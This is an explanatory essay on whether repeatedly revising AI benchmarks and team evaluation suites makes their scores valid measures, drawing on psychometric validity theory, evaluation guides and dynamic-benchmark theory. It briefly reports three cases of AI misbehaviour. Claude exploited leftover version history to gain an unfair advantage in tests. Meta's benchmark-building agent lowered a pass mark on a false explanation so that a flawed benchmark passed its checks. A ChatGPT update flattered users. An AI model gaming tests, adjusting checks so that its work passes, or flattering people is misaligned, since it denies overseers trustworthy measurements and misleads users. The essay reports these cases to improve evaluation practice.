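# Whether Repeatedly Revising AI Benchmarks Makes Them Valid Measures

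## What it means for a benchmark to be valid, and for revision to converge

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be school mathematics problems, exam questions, faulty programs to fix or errands to run in a simulated shop. People read the scores as evidence of abilities such as reasoning or coding skill, and rely partly on them to choose models and steer research. Benchmarks go wrong in many ways, so their makers run a test, find where the system or the test failed, change the test and run it again. The question is whether repeating this cycle often enough makes the scores valid, meaning that they measure what people take them to measure. AI researchers borrowed the term "validity" from psychology.

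*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarks to the computer trade of the 1960s, where buyers compared machines on standard sample jobs before buying one. In the 1980s IBM and DARPA, the US military's research agency, applied the idea to speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors trained their systems on the same public data and submitted them to a referee for scoring. Those tasks were narrow and close to something a customer wanted. Later benchmarks had broader names, such as General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), and people used them to support broader claims.

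### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark has tasks, an environment in which the system works on them, a grader that decides whether an answer passes, and a rule for combining the results into a summary score. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, is one of the simplest. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a survey of 445 benchmark papers, describes it as an attempt to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning through short questions whose answers are graded by exact match.

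In a problem of this type, a baker might fill 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sell 50 rolls, and the model must find how many are left. The testing software sends the problem to the model as a prompt, perhaps with an instruction to finish with a number. The model writes a few lines of working and ends with 22. The grader, here a short piece of code, compares the last number in the reply with the stored answer and records a 1 if they match and a 0 if they don't. A poorly written grader would also record a 0 for "twenty-two". The software then averages the scores for all the problems, so 940 correct answers out of 1,000 become 94%. Validity concerns the next step, which happens outside the software, when somebody writes that the model is good at mathematical reasoning.

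The environment matters far more for agents, meaning AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, than for the baker's rolls, which hardly need one. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives the example of booking a flight in its engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. An agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but a good grader ignores this and checks the airline's database for the reservation. Each attempt also has to start from a clean environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, therefore count everything that an agent can observe or influence on its way to a score as part of the benchmark. In their view, a score supports a claim about a capability only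 if agents need that capability to succeed.

A grader can be a program test, a human reviewer, or another model with written criteria. The rule for combining results from several attempts into a score deserves as much suspicion as the grader. If an agent passes a given task on 75% of attempts, its chance of at least one success in three tries is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, while its chance of three successes is 0.75³, about 42%. Both measures are commonly used, and Anthropic recommends choosing between them based on whether the product needs one good solution or the same good behaviour every time.

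### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places it on a continuum with validity: reliability is agreement between two very similar ways of measuring the same trait, and validity is agreement between two very different ways. The simplest way to check an AI benchmark's reliability is to run the same model twice. A model's output varies from run to run, so a two-point gap between two models may disappear when they are tested again. The US standards institute NIST has developed statistical methods for quantifying this uncertainty and tried them on the scores of 22 leading models on three benchmarks. But a model that had memorised the answers would also score consistently, so reliability alone is little evidence of what a score means.

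Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of a construct, meaning the ability or quality that the test's makers say it measures. The term came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Personality tests were hard to validate because there was no agreed measure of, for example, anxiety to check an anxiety test against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, committee members Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed checking the whole network of predictions that follows from an interpretation of the scores. They argued that this validates "a principle for making inferences" from a test, not the test itself. In their invented example, test scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed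 an exam. The correlation might reflect proneness to anxiety, or merely academic ambition. Ambition becomes a less likely explanation if the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and have almost no relation to career aims or social class.

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) applied this body of theory to the evaluation of generative AI. They note that scores on some mathematics benchmarks correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data. Mathematical skill should be unrelated to this frequency, so the correlation is evidence against reading the scores as a pure measure of skill.

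Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), sorted threats to validity into two kinds, and a test can have both. First, a test may leave out part of the construct. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from exams taken without a calculator. The exam writers chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can do arithmetic with large, awkward numbers. Second, a test may measure something outside the construct. If a reasoning test accepts answers only in an elaborate data format, it partly measures skill at formatting.

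Criterion validity is how well a test score predicts an outcome that people care about outside the test. To measure it, researchers give the test, obtain an independent measure of the outcome for the same subjects, and compute the correlation. For a coding benchmark, the outcome might be the share of a model's patches that maintainers of real software projects accept. The test need not resemble the outcome. Cronbach and Meehl observe that an employer may care a good deal about what a block test score predicts while having no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks. Messick later treated this kind of evidence as one of several parts of construct validity. Keeping the two separate is useful here because a team can check a prediction without first agreeing on what reasoning is.

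Campbell and Fiske added two more checks. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with tests of different constructs. Their classic example of a failure was a George Washington University test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, and on the whole correlated more closely with subtests of general mental alertness, so there was little reason to believe that social intelligence was a separate trait. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias. Its accuracy score ranks models more as reasoning tests do than as other bias tests do. A good BBQ accuracy score may therefore largely reflect good reasoning.

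Wallach and colleagues use a four-level scheme, adapted from political science, to explain how a benchmark ends up measuring the wrong thing. The first level is the background concept, the loose set of meanings around a word such as "demeaning". The second is an explicit definition that connects the concept to things one can observe, for instance a list of linguistic patterns such as comparing a social group to an animal. The third is the instruments (annotators' guidelines, classifiers, scoring rules), and the fourth is the measurements. Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers tend to go straight from the loose concept to the instruments, which leaves it unclear exactly what the numbers measure. The scheme also separates two kinds of mistake. If a software bug drops one pattern from the total, the instrument is at fault, and a code audit can find the bug. If the definition omits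 a pattern that disabled people find demeaning, such as calling them "inspirational", the measure is too narrow even if the code is flawless.

### Contamination and saturation

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The risk is constant because developers train models on much of the public web, and many benchmarks are public. Bean and colleagues warn that the risk rises when benchmark makers reuse old exams and datasets. Long before language models, Messick described a similar problem in readers who already know the passage in a comprehension test and musicians who "sight-read" a piece they have practised. Their scores are too high for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. One remedy is to keep the test data secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme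 that tests models on data they cannot have seen.

Practice on similar material is a harder case than leaked answers. Cronbach and Meehl address it with a rule from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen: a test remains a fair measure of intellectual functioning if coaching that raises a pupil's score also improves the pupil's schoolwork, but it is a poor test if coaching improves only the test-taking. By the same reasoning, training a model on benchmark-like problems does not harm validity as long as the model improves equally at the real work.

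A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near the ceiling and users can no longer use it to tell them apart. Shortly before that point, the scores become hard to interpret. A model that moves from 96% to 98% has halved its errors, yet the gain looks trivial. A saturated benchmark may still be a valid measure of its construct, and Anthropic advises teams to keep running such tests to detect lost abilities.

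### Extension, repair and replacement

One of the three forms of revision is extension, which adds tests for newly found failures. For example, if a support agent refunds the wrong order, the team writes a task in which the customer has two orders. Many teams find such failures through error analysis, in which they read a system's outputs, note what went wrong and sort the faults into types.

Repair removes a defect, meaning a fault in a task or grader that makes the score disagree with the quality of the answer. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with less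 restrictive software around the model, Opus 4.5 scored 95%. The original score was therefore badly misleading, although repair alone may account for less than the full 53-point gain, because Anthropic does not separate the effects of the two changes.

Replacement means retiring a benchmark and adopting a new one. GLUE consisted of tasks in which a system classified single sentences or pairs of sentences. Its successor, SuperGLUE, added question answering and working out which words refer to the same thing. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that a model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, and called this a milestone toward general AI. Raji and colleagues criticised how GLUE's tasks had been chosen. GLUE's makers had gathered some 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then selected among them mostly on practical grounds such as licences, file formats and room for improvement.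 No theory of what language understanding consists of guided the choice. A new benchmark can fix other faults in the old one and still lack such a theory.

On the four-level scheme, repair changes the instruments. Extension mostly does too, though a team sometimes learns from a new failure that its definition was too narrow. Replacement gives the makers a chance to reconsider the concept, which they may not take. All three require new validation, since Cronbach and Meehl held that even a new way of scoring an old test must be validated on fresh data. A correlation between version one and some real-world outcome can't be assumed to hold for version two.

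### Three meanings of "converge"

A sequence converges when its terms settle toward a limit. People who hope that revision converges may have different limits in mind. One is that each round turns up fewer faulty tasks and graders, until reviewers find none. Another is that the tests cover the failures that matter, including those nobody happened to notice earlier. The most demanding is that scores predict whatever the makers wanted them to predict. Progress toward this third limit is bound to be gradual, since validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none", as Messick wrote in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990).

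Revision can converge without making a benchmark valid, as an invented example shows. A shop keeps an evaluation suite, the set of tests that one team maintains for its own product, with 40 refund requests that all include an order number. Reviewers find eight defects in the first round, two in the second and none in the third. On the corrected suite, agent A passes 38 tasks and agent B passes 34. But half of the shop's live customers have lost their order number. Agent A resolves 95% of requests with a number and 50% of those without, while agent B resolves 85% and 70%. Over all live requests, B therefore resolves 77.5% and A resolves 72.5%, but a shop that relied on the suite would deploy A.

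Now the team notices the problem and extends the suite.

| What the score covers | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks with order numbers, no defects left | 95% | 85% |
| The same, plus 10 tasks without order numbers | 86% | 82% |
| The same, plus 40 tasks without order numbers | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Live requests | 72.5% | 77.5% |

With ten new tasks, the suite covers both kinds of request and contains no defects, but it still ranks the agents incorrectly because requests involving lost order numbers make up a fifth of the suite and half of live requests. The team cannot find the right proportion by inspecting or rerunning its tests. It has to count live requests, which provides evidence from outside the revision cycle. Conversely, a suite with several faulty tasks may rank agents correctly if the faults lower all their scores about equally.

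The limit that revisions approach also moves. Suppose next year the shop starts sending order numbers by text message and few customers lose them. The 80-task suite, which had been accurate, would then favour the wrong agent. Wallach and colleagues hold that evaluators must re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context, and Shao and colleagues call for fresh checks after any change to the tasks, the agents or the graders. New models can also create defects in tests that used to work. On one airline-booking problem in τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that a weaker model would have missed. The loophole served the customer better than the expected solution, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

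The hopeful view that repeated revision can make a benchmark valid has a precedent in the thermometer. People first trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with the sense of hot and cold. Thermometers then proved steadier than that sense and fitted into a theory of heat, so nobody would have corrected one by touch any more. Cronbach and Meehl called this lifting ourselves by our bootstraps, and thought it legitimate. Anthropic similarly tells developers that failures become test cases, test cases prevent regressions, and the value of the tests compounds as long as somebody maintains them.

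Raji and colleagues are sceptical of benchmarks of general ability. The title of their paper comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world, but finds an arbitrary series of rooms. They write that the way to fix such a museum is "not to add more rooms". They would use benchmarks only for concrete, well-scoped tasks, and study broader abilities in other ways, such as systematic test suites, audits and error analysis.

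## How development teams build and extend their own evaluations

The shop in the invented example would have deployed the wrong agent because its test suite did not reflect what customers asked for. Companies with a product in use can check for this problem by logging real conversations. Hamel Husain, a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies build AI products, and Shreya Shankar, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers how to turn such logs into tests. In *Evals for AI Engineers*, Shankar and Husain (2026) call their method the "Analyze-Measure-Improve" lifecycle. Their online guide, *AI Evals*, gives the details, and Anthropic's guide covers similar material for agents.

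### One round of the cycle

Teams build their evaluations from traces. A trace is a complete record of one session, including the user's messages, the system's replies, and every tool call and document in between. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, suggest starting with about 100 varied traces. Someone who knows the subject reads at least 30 of them without a model's help and writes free-form notes on whatever looks wrong. Beginners can stop at the first fault in each trace, because early mistakes tend to cause later ones. The notes should include faults the model didn't cause. If a support agent says an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reviewer records the missing link even if the agent had no way to fetch one.

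Next the team groups the notes by type of fault and counts the notes in each group. A model can propose the groups, but a person has to check them. Husain and Shankar warn that a model might group "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" together as login issues, although the two need different fixes. On their own projects, error analysis and evaluation have together taken 60–80% of development time.

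Many faults don't need a test. Teams often find that they never told the model what they wanted, and they fix the fault by adding a line to the prompt. For faults that persist, the team writes a grader, preferably one for each type of fault. Code is enough when the grader can apply a fixed rule, such as checking that the database now holds exactly one new contact. When grading requires judgement, another model reads the output and returns pass or fail.

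Model graders also make mistakes, so the team compares each one with human labels, ideally on 100 to 200 examples per type of fault. The team puts a few examples in the grader's prompt, uses a larger share to revise the prompt, and holds back the rest for a final check. Husain and Shankar track both the share of real failures that the grader catches and the share of good outputs that it passes. A single agreement figure can make a useless grader look accurate, because if 90% of outputs are good, a grader that passes everything agrees with the human reviewer 90% of the time.

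Even a fairly accurate grader can produce a failure rate far from the true one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations contain a certain fault, and the grader catches 80% of the bad conversations but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It flags 16 bad conversations and 49 good ones, so the team sees a failure rate of 6.5% when the true rate is 2%. The team can correct this only if it has used human labels to measure both of the grader's rates. The corrected failure rate is then (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%.

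The tasks and graders then form a regression suite, which the team runs on every change to check that old faults stay fixed. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures a good start, and expects a regression suite to pass at nearly 100%. Harder tasks begin with a low pass rate and move into the regression suite once the agent handles them reliably. Descript, which makes video-editing software, built its suite from real user projects. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) reports that Descript's suite returns results in under six hours for each model change.

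Meanwhile, the team keeps reading traces. Husain and Shankar suggest reviewing at least 100 fresh ones every two to four weeks, and again after any incident. The team adds new kinds of failure to the suite as tasks.

### A leasing assistant, twice round the cycle

*A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes how the team at Nurture Boss, which makes an AI assistant for apartment leasing, built a simple viewer for conversations and wrote notes on dozens of them. Three types of fault accounted for over 60% of all problems: awkward conversation flow, failure to hand over to a human, and trouble with rescheduling. The assistant got dates wrong 66% of the time when people wrote things like "let's schedule a tour two weeks from now". The team sorted the date errors, wrote tests for them and worked on the assistant until its success rate with dates rose from 33% to 95%.

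Husain gives results for only that one round, so this second round is invented. The team reads 100 new conversations and finds few date errors, but 12 failed handovers. It writes 20 test conversations in which the assistant should fetch a human, and changes the prompt until the assistant passes 18 of them. The date tests still pass. A week later, the leasing staff complain that the assistant now transfers people who only want to know about parking. Every handover test called for a handover, so an assistant that always fetched a human would have scored 100%. The team adds 20 conversations that the assistant should finish by itself, and the assistant passes 8 of them.

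The handover score has fallen from 90% to 65% since the day before, although the assistant hasn't changed, and the lower figure is the better measure. Anthropic had to guard against the same mistake when it built tests for web search in Claude.ai. Its team wrote some queries that called for a search and others that the model should answer from memory, and needed many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests to get the right balance between searching and answering from memory.

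Scores from successive versions of a growing suite are therefore hard to compare. Husain and Shankar accept this and recommend tracking long-term progress through product measures such as revenue or the number of customers who leave. The 95% result for dates shows that the team fixed the kinds of date error it had found. It measures date handling in general only to the extent that the dates in the tests resemble those tenants mention.

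### Tests first or errors first

Anthropic recommends writing tests before the agent can pass them, a practice called eval-driven development. Two engineers who read the same specification may disagree about an edge case, and writing the test forces them to settle it. When a new model comes out, the team can rerun the tests that used to fail and quickly see which planned features have become possible. A team that waits too long to write tests has to work out what counts as success from a system that is already running.

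In *Should I practice eval-driven development?* (2025), Husain and Shankar answer "Generally no." They argue that a language model, unlike ordinary software, can fail in so many ways that nobody can predict which will matter. In their view, teams that write tests for imagined errors waste effort on measures that have no effect on quality. They make an exception for constraints that a team can state exactly in advance, such as never mentioning competitors.

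The two camps are close in practice, since Anthropic also wants the first tasks to come from real failures. They differ mainly over features that don't exist yet, and over whether a team can describe a good answer before seeing any.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the offline tests generally looked good and that users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk, but none of its pre-launch tests tracked it. If the company had written a test for each of its rules, it would have had a test for sycophancy.

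A fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supports the errors-first side. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 2026 change that was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The change passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Few people would have thought in advance to test how well an agent codes after its user has been away for an hour.

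These cases suggest that teams should begin by writing tests for requirements they have already written down, and add other tests only as errors appear. The choice also affects how scores should be read, because tests based on one system's errors target that system's weaknesses and may be harder for it than for a rival with different weaknesses. This matters much more when a team uses the suite to choose between models than when it only wants to fix its own product.

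### Standards that shift as people read

A small user study offers evidence on whether people can define a good answer in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine practitioners to build graders for a model that processed 100 tweets. The model had to pick out up to three well-known entities from each tweet, write a sentence about each entity, and leave out hashtags. The tool EvalGen proposed criteria and wrote several candidate graders for each. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen kept the graders that best matched their marks. Each participant had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud while working.

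The participants' criteria changed as they read the outputs. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, both decided to accept those in which most entities were proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike". The participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it," and couldn't decide whether the change broke the rule on hashtags.

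Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and conclude that nobody can fully set the criteria before judging outputs. The study supports that conclusion for the first hour of work on an unfamiliar task. They also suspect that criteria never fully settle, because people keep adapting them to whatever the model produces. That is more speculative, since the nine participants were volunteers who worked on one small task and had no time for many rounds of revision.

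Drift can mean that people are learning what they wanted, in which case the new definition is better. It can also mean that they have grown used to the model's habits and lowered their standards. The change to the proper-noun rule could be either. An output with two proper nouns and one common noun fails under the old rule and passes under the new one, so the score rises while the model stays the same. Husain and Shankar advise relabelling the affected examples whenever the criteria change. This makes old and new scores comparable, but the team still has to decide which rule was right.

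The standards people apply to AI answers also change without deliberate revision. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and can vote that both are bad. They analysed 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher on the same pairs, so stricter new voters cannot explain the whole rise. Judgements about which model was better held steady in 2024, when the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

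Raters' standards can also drift towards leniency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated the same control idea 0.44 points higher in a second wave than in the first. Tuning a model grader to the first wave of ratings seemed to improve the AI-generated ideas in the second, but the gain disappeared once the researchers subtracted each rater's drift on the control idea.

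Leaving the wording alone therefore doesn't keep a team's pass mark fixed. The team can store a set of old outputs and have reviewers grade them again, mixed in with new ones, to see how far the standard has moved. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this remedy by estimating the monthly drift for each model from votes on pairs of other models. Subtracting that drift cut the average upward trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

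### When to stop reading

Husain and Shankar tell teams to read at least 100 traces and to stop when further traces no longer reveal new types of fault or change the existing types. Qualitative researchers call this point theoretical saturation. Stopping there is a sensible way to limit reading time, but it gives little evidence about rare faults. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 100, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it (0.99¹⁰⁰). For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, the chance is 90%, yet a product with a million conversations a month would produce that fault about 1,000 times a month. Statisticians can estimate the share of failures not yet seen, but reading until no new faults appear does not produce that estimate.

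The sample is usually not random either. In the procedure that Husain and Shankar recommend, an AI agent does part of the search after the first 30 traces, looking for likely instances of faults already noted. This collects examples quickly but may also bring on saturation early, because traces chosen for their resemblance to known faults are less likely to contain unknown ones. Selecting traces by user complaints misses faults that users don't report. Husain and Shankar therefore advise including some randomly chosen traces in every batch.

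A suite can also be too narrow or too small to detect a fault. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released an instruction that told Claude Code to keep its final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no regressions. After users complained about the product's quality, the company ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. InfoQ (2026) attributes the miss to a suite that was too narrow. In a suite of 100 tasks, a 3% drop is about three tasks, which ordinary variation between runs can hide.

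### Cycles run by AI agents

Engineers at Meta use an AI agent to do much of the work of building and revising benchmarks. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) describe how the agent writes a query that selects past code changes as tasks, has several models attempt them, and checks the pass rates. A benchmark is acceptable if models in a stronger tier beat those in a weaker tier by at least five points and every pass rate lies between 10% and 85%. Otherwise, the agent looks for the cause, revises the query, the prompt or the pass mark, and tries again. A human reviews every accepted benchmark.

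In one early run, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% because somebody had entered an invalid model name. The agent attributed the score to low ability and lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60 out of 100. The benchmark then passed the checks, although three models' scores lay within 1.2 points of one another, and the team later withdrew it. Anthropic's guide warns that a task nobody passes in many attempts is usually broken, and suspecting a fault would have helped here too. The agent must now confirm that runs worked before interpreting their scores, and it may change the pass mark only as a last resort.

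The rule that stronger models must score higher assumes part of the result. Shahidi and colleagues ranked the models by release order and public test results. For one group of developers, the first set of tasks barely separated Opus 4.7 (70%) from Sonnet 4.6 (68%). The agent then rewrote its query to favour larger code changes. This replaced 81 of the 96 tasks and widened the gap to eight points (67% against 59%). But if those developers mostly make small changes, the first set gave the more useful answer, that the two models would serve them about equally well.

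Shahidi and colleagues recognise the danger and tested the finished benchmarks on comparisons they had not used to build them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of tasks and the older GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% at a high reasoning setting and 54.4% at a low one. The benchmarks therefore detect more than the quirks of the models used to build them. In these tests, though, the researchers still treat the expected order as correct and do not compare scores with an outcome such as whether developers keep the agents' code.

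In another experiment, they replaced the grader with one that read only each agent's own account of its work and never looked at the code. It still put all five pairs of models in the expected order, which shows that a correct ranking proves little about a grader. The automatic checks rejected it only because it passed at least 90% of every model's attempts, and they would have accepted it with a pass mark of 94. Engineers who reviewed samples by hand found other faults, rating 6 of 30 tasks as poor and 5 of 58 verdicts as wrong. In all five, the grader had failed an agent for leaving out details that the task description never mentioned. The automatic checks can't detect such a fault if it lowers every model's score equally.

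Adding more model graders would not necessarily help. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that when models evaluate other models' evaluations, the verdicts can come to agree with one another while moving away from human judgement.

Bad data can also mislead an automated cycle. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBench*, built a benchmark for models that predict the daily flow of American rivers. It sorts river basins into groups, such as dry or snowy ones. Groups on which even the best model does poorly count for up to three times as much in the next round, while solved groups move to a regression set. A loop like this could easily end up chasing broken gauges, so a group must pass three checks before it gains weight:

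- At least two independent machine-learning models must do badly on it.
- A conventional hydrological model must do acceptably, as a sign that the available data make prediction possible.
- The measurements must be physically plausible. Over a long period, for instance, a river can't carry away more water than has fallen on its basin.

A language model helps with unclear cases. For example, a long flat stretch of readings may come from a steady release of water on a dammed river, but elsewhere it probably comes from a stuck sensor.

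The second check can discard real weaknesses if the comparison model is poor. The benchmark's simple reference model underestimates peak flows by 41%, compared with 34% for a leading machine-learning model. If that were the only comparison, floods would seem unpredictable from the data. But the US National Water Model underestimates peak flows by only 13%, so Sun and colleagues conclude that better flood prediction is possible. Unlike most builders of language benchmarks, they also get new measurements every day that no model can have seen in training.

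### What teams don't publish

Most evidence on these cycles comes from people who sell something related to them. Husain and Shankar teach a paid course, and Anthropic sells the models that its guide helps developers use. Their accounts still show convincingly that reading traces uncovers faults that general-purpose scores miss. In interviews for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), other people who build products on language models were similarly critical, often calling traditional metrics "bordering on useless". But success stories about selected clients can't show how often the method works, or how those clients would have fared without it.

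Teams may also rely less on automated suites than the guides imply. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners with deployed systems, and finds that 74% of production agents depend primarily on human evaluation.

To test whether extending a suite makes its scores more valid, a team would have to publish, for many releases, the score beforehand and what happened to users afterwards. For Nurture Boss, that might mean comparing the score on date tests with the share of tours booked for the right day. The reports from OpenAI and Anthropic come closest, because they compare reassuring test results with what users then experienced. But both companies wrote them because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often a good score is followed by a good release.

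## What theory says about testing that follows known failures

One can work out how much the revision cycle would achieve if everyone did nearly perfect work, even without release-by-release records from teams. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses a loop in which developers fit a model to some data, annotators collect the cases it gets wrong, and organisers mix those cases into the data for the next model. This is an idealised form of adversarial data collection, which other researchers have studied in experiments. It also resembles a product team adding each new failure to its test suite and then working on the product until the suite passes.

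### A loop that collects a model's errors

In this theory, a distribution is a set of cases together with how often each one comes up. A model's risk on a distribution is the probability that it gets a case drawn from that distribution wrong. Developers rarely find the best possible model, so Shirali and colleagues assume that, on any data, developers find a model whose risk is at most a fixed amount, ε, above the lowest achievable. If a perfect model exists and ε is 0.1, every new model gets at most 10% of its data wrong.

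The aim is low risk on one fixed target distribution, which represents all the cases of interest. An error of ε on this distribution isn't good enough, because the last 10% of cases may be the ones that matter most to users. The theory unrealistically assumes that annotators can find all of any model's errors on the target distribution, in their true proportions. Shirali and colleagues point out that this makes their negative results stronger, since real annotators will do worse. The examples below also assume that the starting data match the target.

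If developers could fit their data perfectly (ε = 0), no model would repeat an earlier model's error. A majority vote of three models would then always be right, because no two would be wrong on the same case.

With ε = 0.1, two models can be wrong on the same case, but not often. The first model gets at most 10% of cases wrong. The second learns from a mix that is half original data and half the first model's errors. It gets at most 10% of this mix wrong, so it gets at most 20% of the first model's errors wrong, even if all its mistakes are in that half. Both models are therefore wrong on at most 20% of 10%, or 2%, of cases. The third model's data have three equal parts, so by the same reasoning it gets at most 30% of either earlier model's errors wrong. The vote fails only when at least two models are wrong on the same case, and the probability of that is a product of two small numbers,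 so the risk of the vote is of order ε². Ignoring constants, three rounds reduce the error from 0.1 to 0.01.

The constants are large, though. Adding up the three pairs of models gives a bound of 11ε², which at ε = 0.1 is 0.11, no better than a single model. The guarantee starts to help when ε is below about 0.09, and at ε = 0.01 the bound is 0.0011, about nine times better than one model. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so a team that ships only its newest version gets no benefit from it. Because the original data make up a shrinking part of the mix, the newest model's error on them at ε = 0.1 could be as high as 20% in the second round and 30% in the third.

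### Why further rounds may not help

Shirali and colleagues prove that no number of further rounds can guarantee a risk below ε²/8. Their proof constructs a counterexample. Suppose there are 800 equally common cases and ε = 0.1. Each new model gets 20 cases wrong, including case 1, which every model misses, and 19 that no earlier model missed. The annotators pass on all 20 errors, but case 1 is only 5% of the batch. The next model can miss case 1 and 19 fresh cases and still have an error of 5% on every earlier batch and 2.5% on the original data. Both are well within the 10% limit, so developers never have to deal with case 1. After 20 rounds, each batch has so little weight in the mix that new models can repeat old sets of errors. Every vote gets case 1 wrong, so its risk is at least 1/800, which is ε²/8.

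Shirali and colleagues call this a form of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. By the tenth model, the mix has ten parts of 10% each. A model could get one entire part wrong, repeating errors that developers had fixed long before, and stay within the limit.

The floor depends on judging models by their average error. Anthropic advises aiming for a pass rate of nearly 100% on a regression suite, and a team that follows this advice comes closer to the case of ε = 0, where errors don't recur. But a batch in the theory contains every case of its kind, while a real suite contains only a few examples, so passing them all helps only to the extent that the fix also works on the other cases.

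The theorem shows that a bad sequence can occur, but not how often. To find out, Shirali and colleagues simulated the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. They trained a small network and kept only the examples it got right, which ensured that a perfect model existed. They then trained a series of new networks, each giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones had missed. In 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, lasting 20 rounds or more, the average error of the vote levelled off above zero.

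They took the steady spread between runs as a sign that good and bad runs stay that way. Their other results don't fit this well, since the error of the vote after four rounds on CIFAR-10 barely predicted its error after 25 (a correlation of 0.18). The final error correlated more strongly, at 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on SNLI, with how closely the first few models resembled the constructed bad case, in which pairs of models share errors mainly on cases that the vote also gets wrong. So the bad case does seem to capture something that happens in ordinary training. However, the networks were tiny, with 40,000 and 120,000 adjustable parameters, and the simulation reweighted existing examples, whereas a real project would have people find new ones. The results are therefore little guide to the size of the problem for current models.

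A more elaborate design reduces the error below ε². The organisers run the three-round loop three times, which gives three committees of three models. The second committee starts from the original data mixed with the cases the first committee got wrong, and the third also adds the second's errors. The committees then vote. The first committee is wrong on about ε² of cases. Each model in the second committee has trained on those cases and gets a fraction of about ε of them wrong, so the two committees are wrong together on about ε² × ε = ε³ of cases, or 0.001 when ε = 0.1.

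The second committee's vote doesn't guarantee a risk as low as ε⁴, because its members may all miss the same cases. Shirali and colleagues construct an example in which the risk stays at ε³/2. They prove that the risk is at most 543ε³, which is lower than the simpler loop's 11ε² only when ε is below about 0.02. The design also needs nine rounds, and a third level would need 27. Shirali and colleagues knew of no real project that had run more than 20.

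### Drift towards wrong labels

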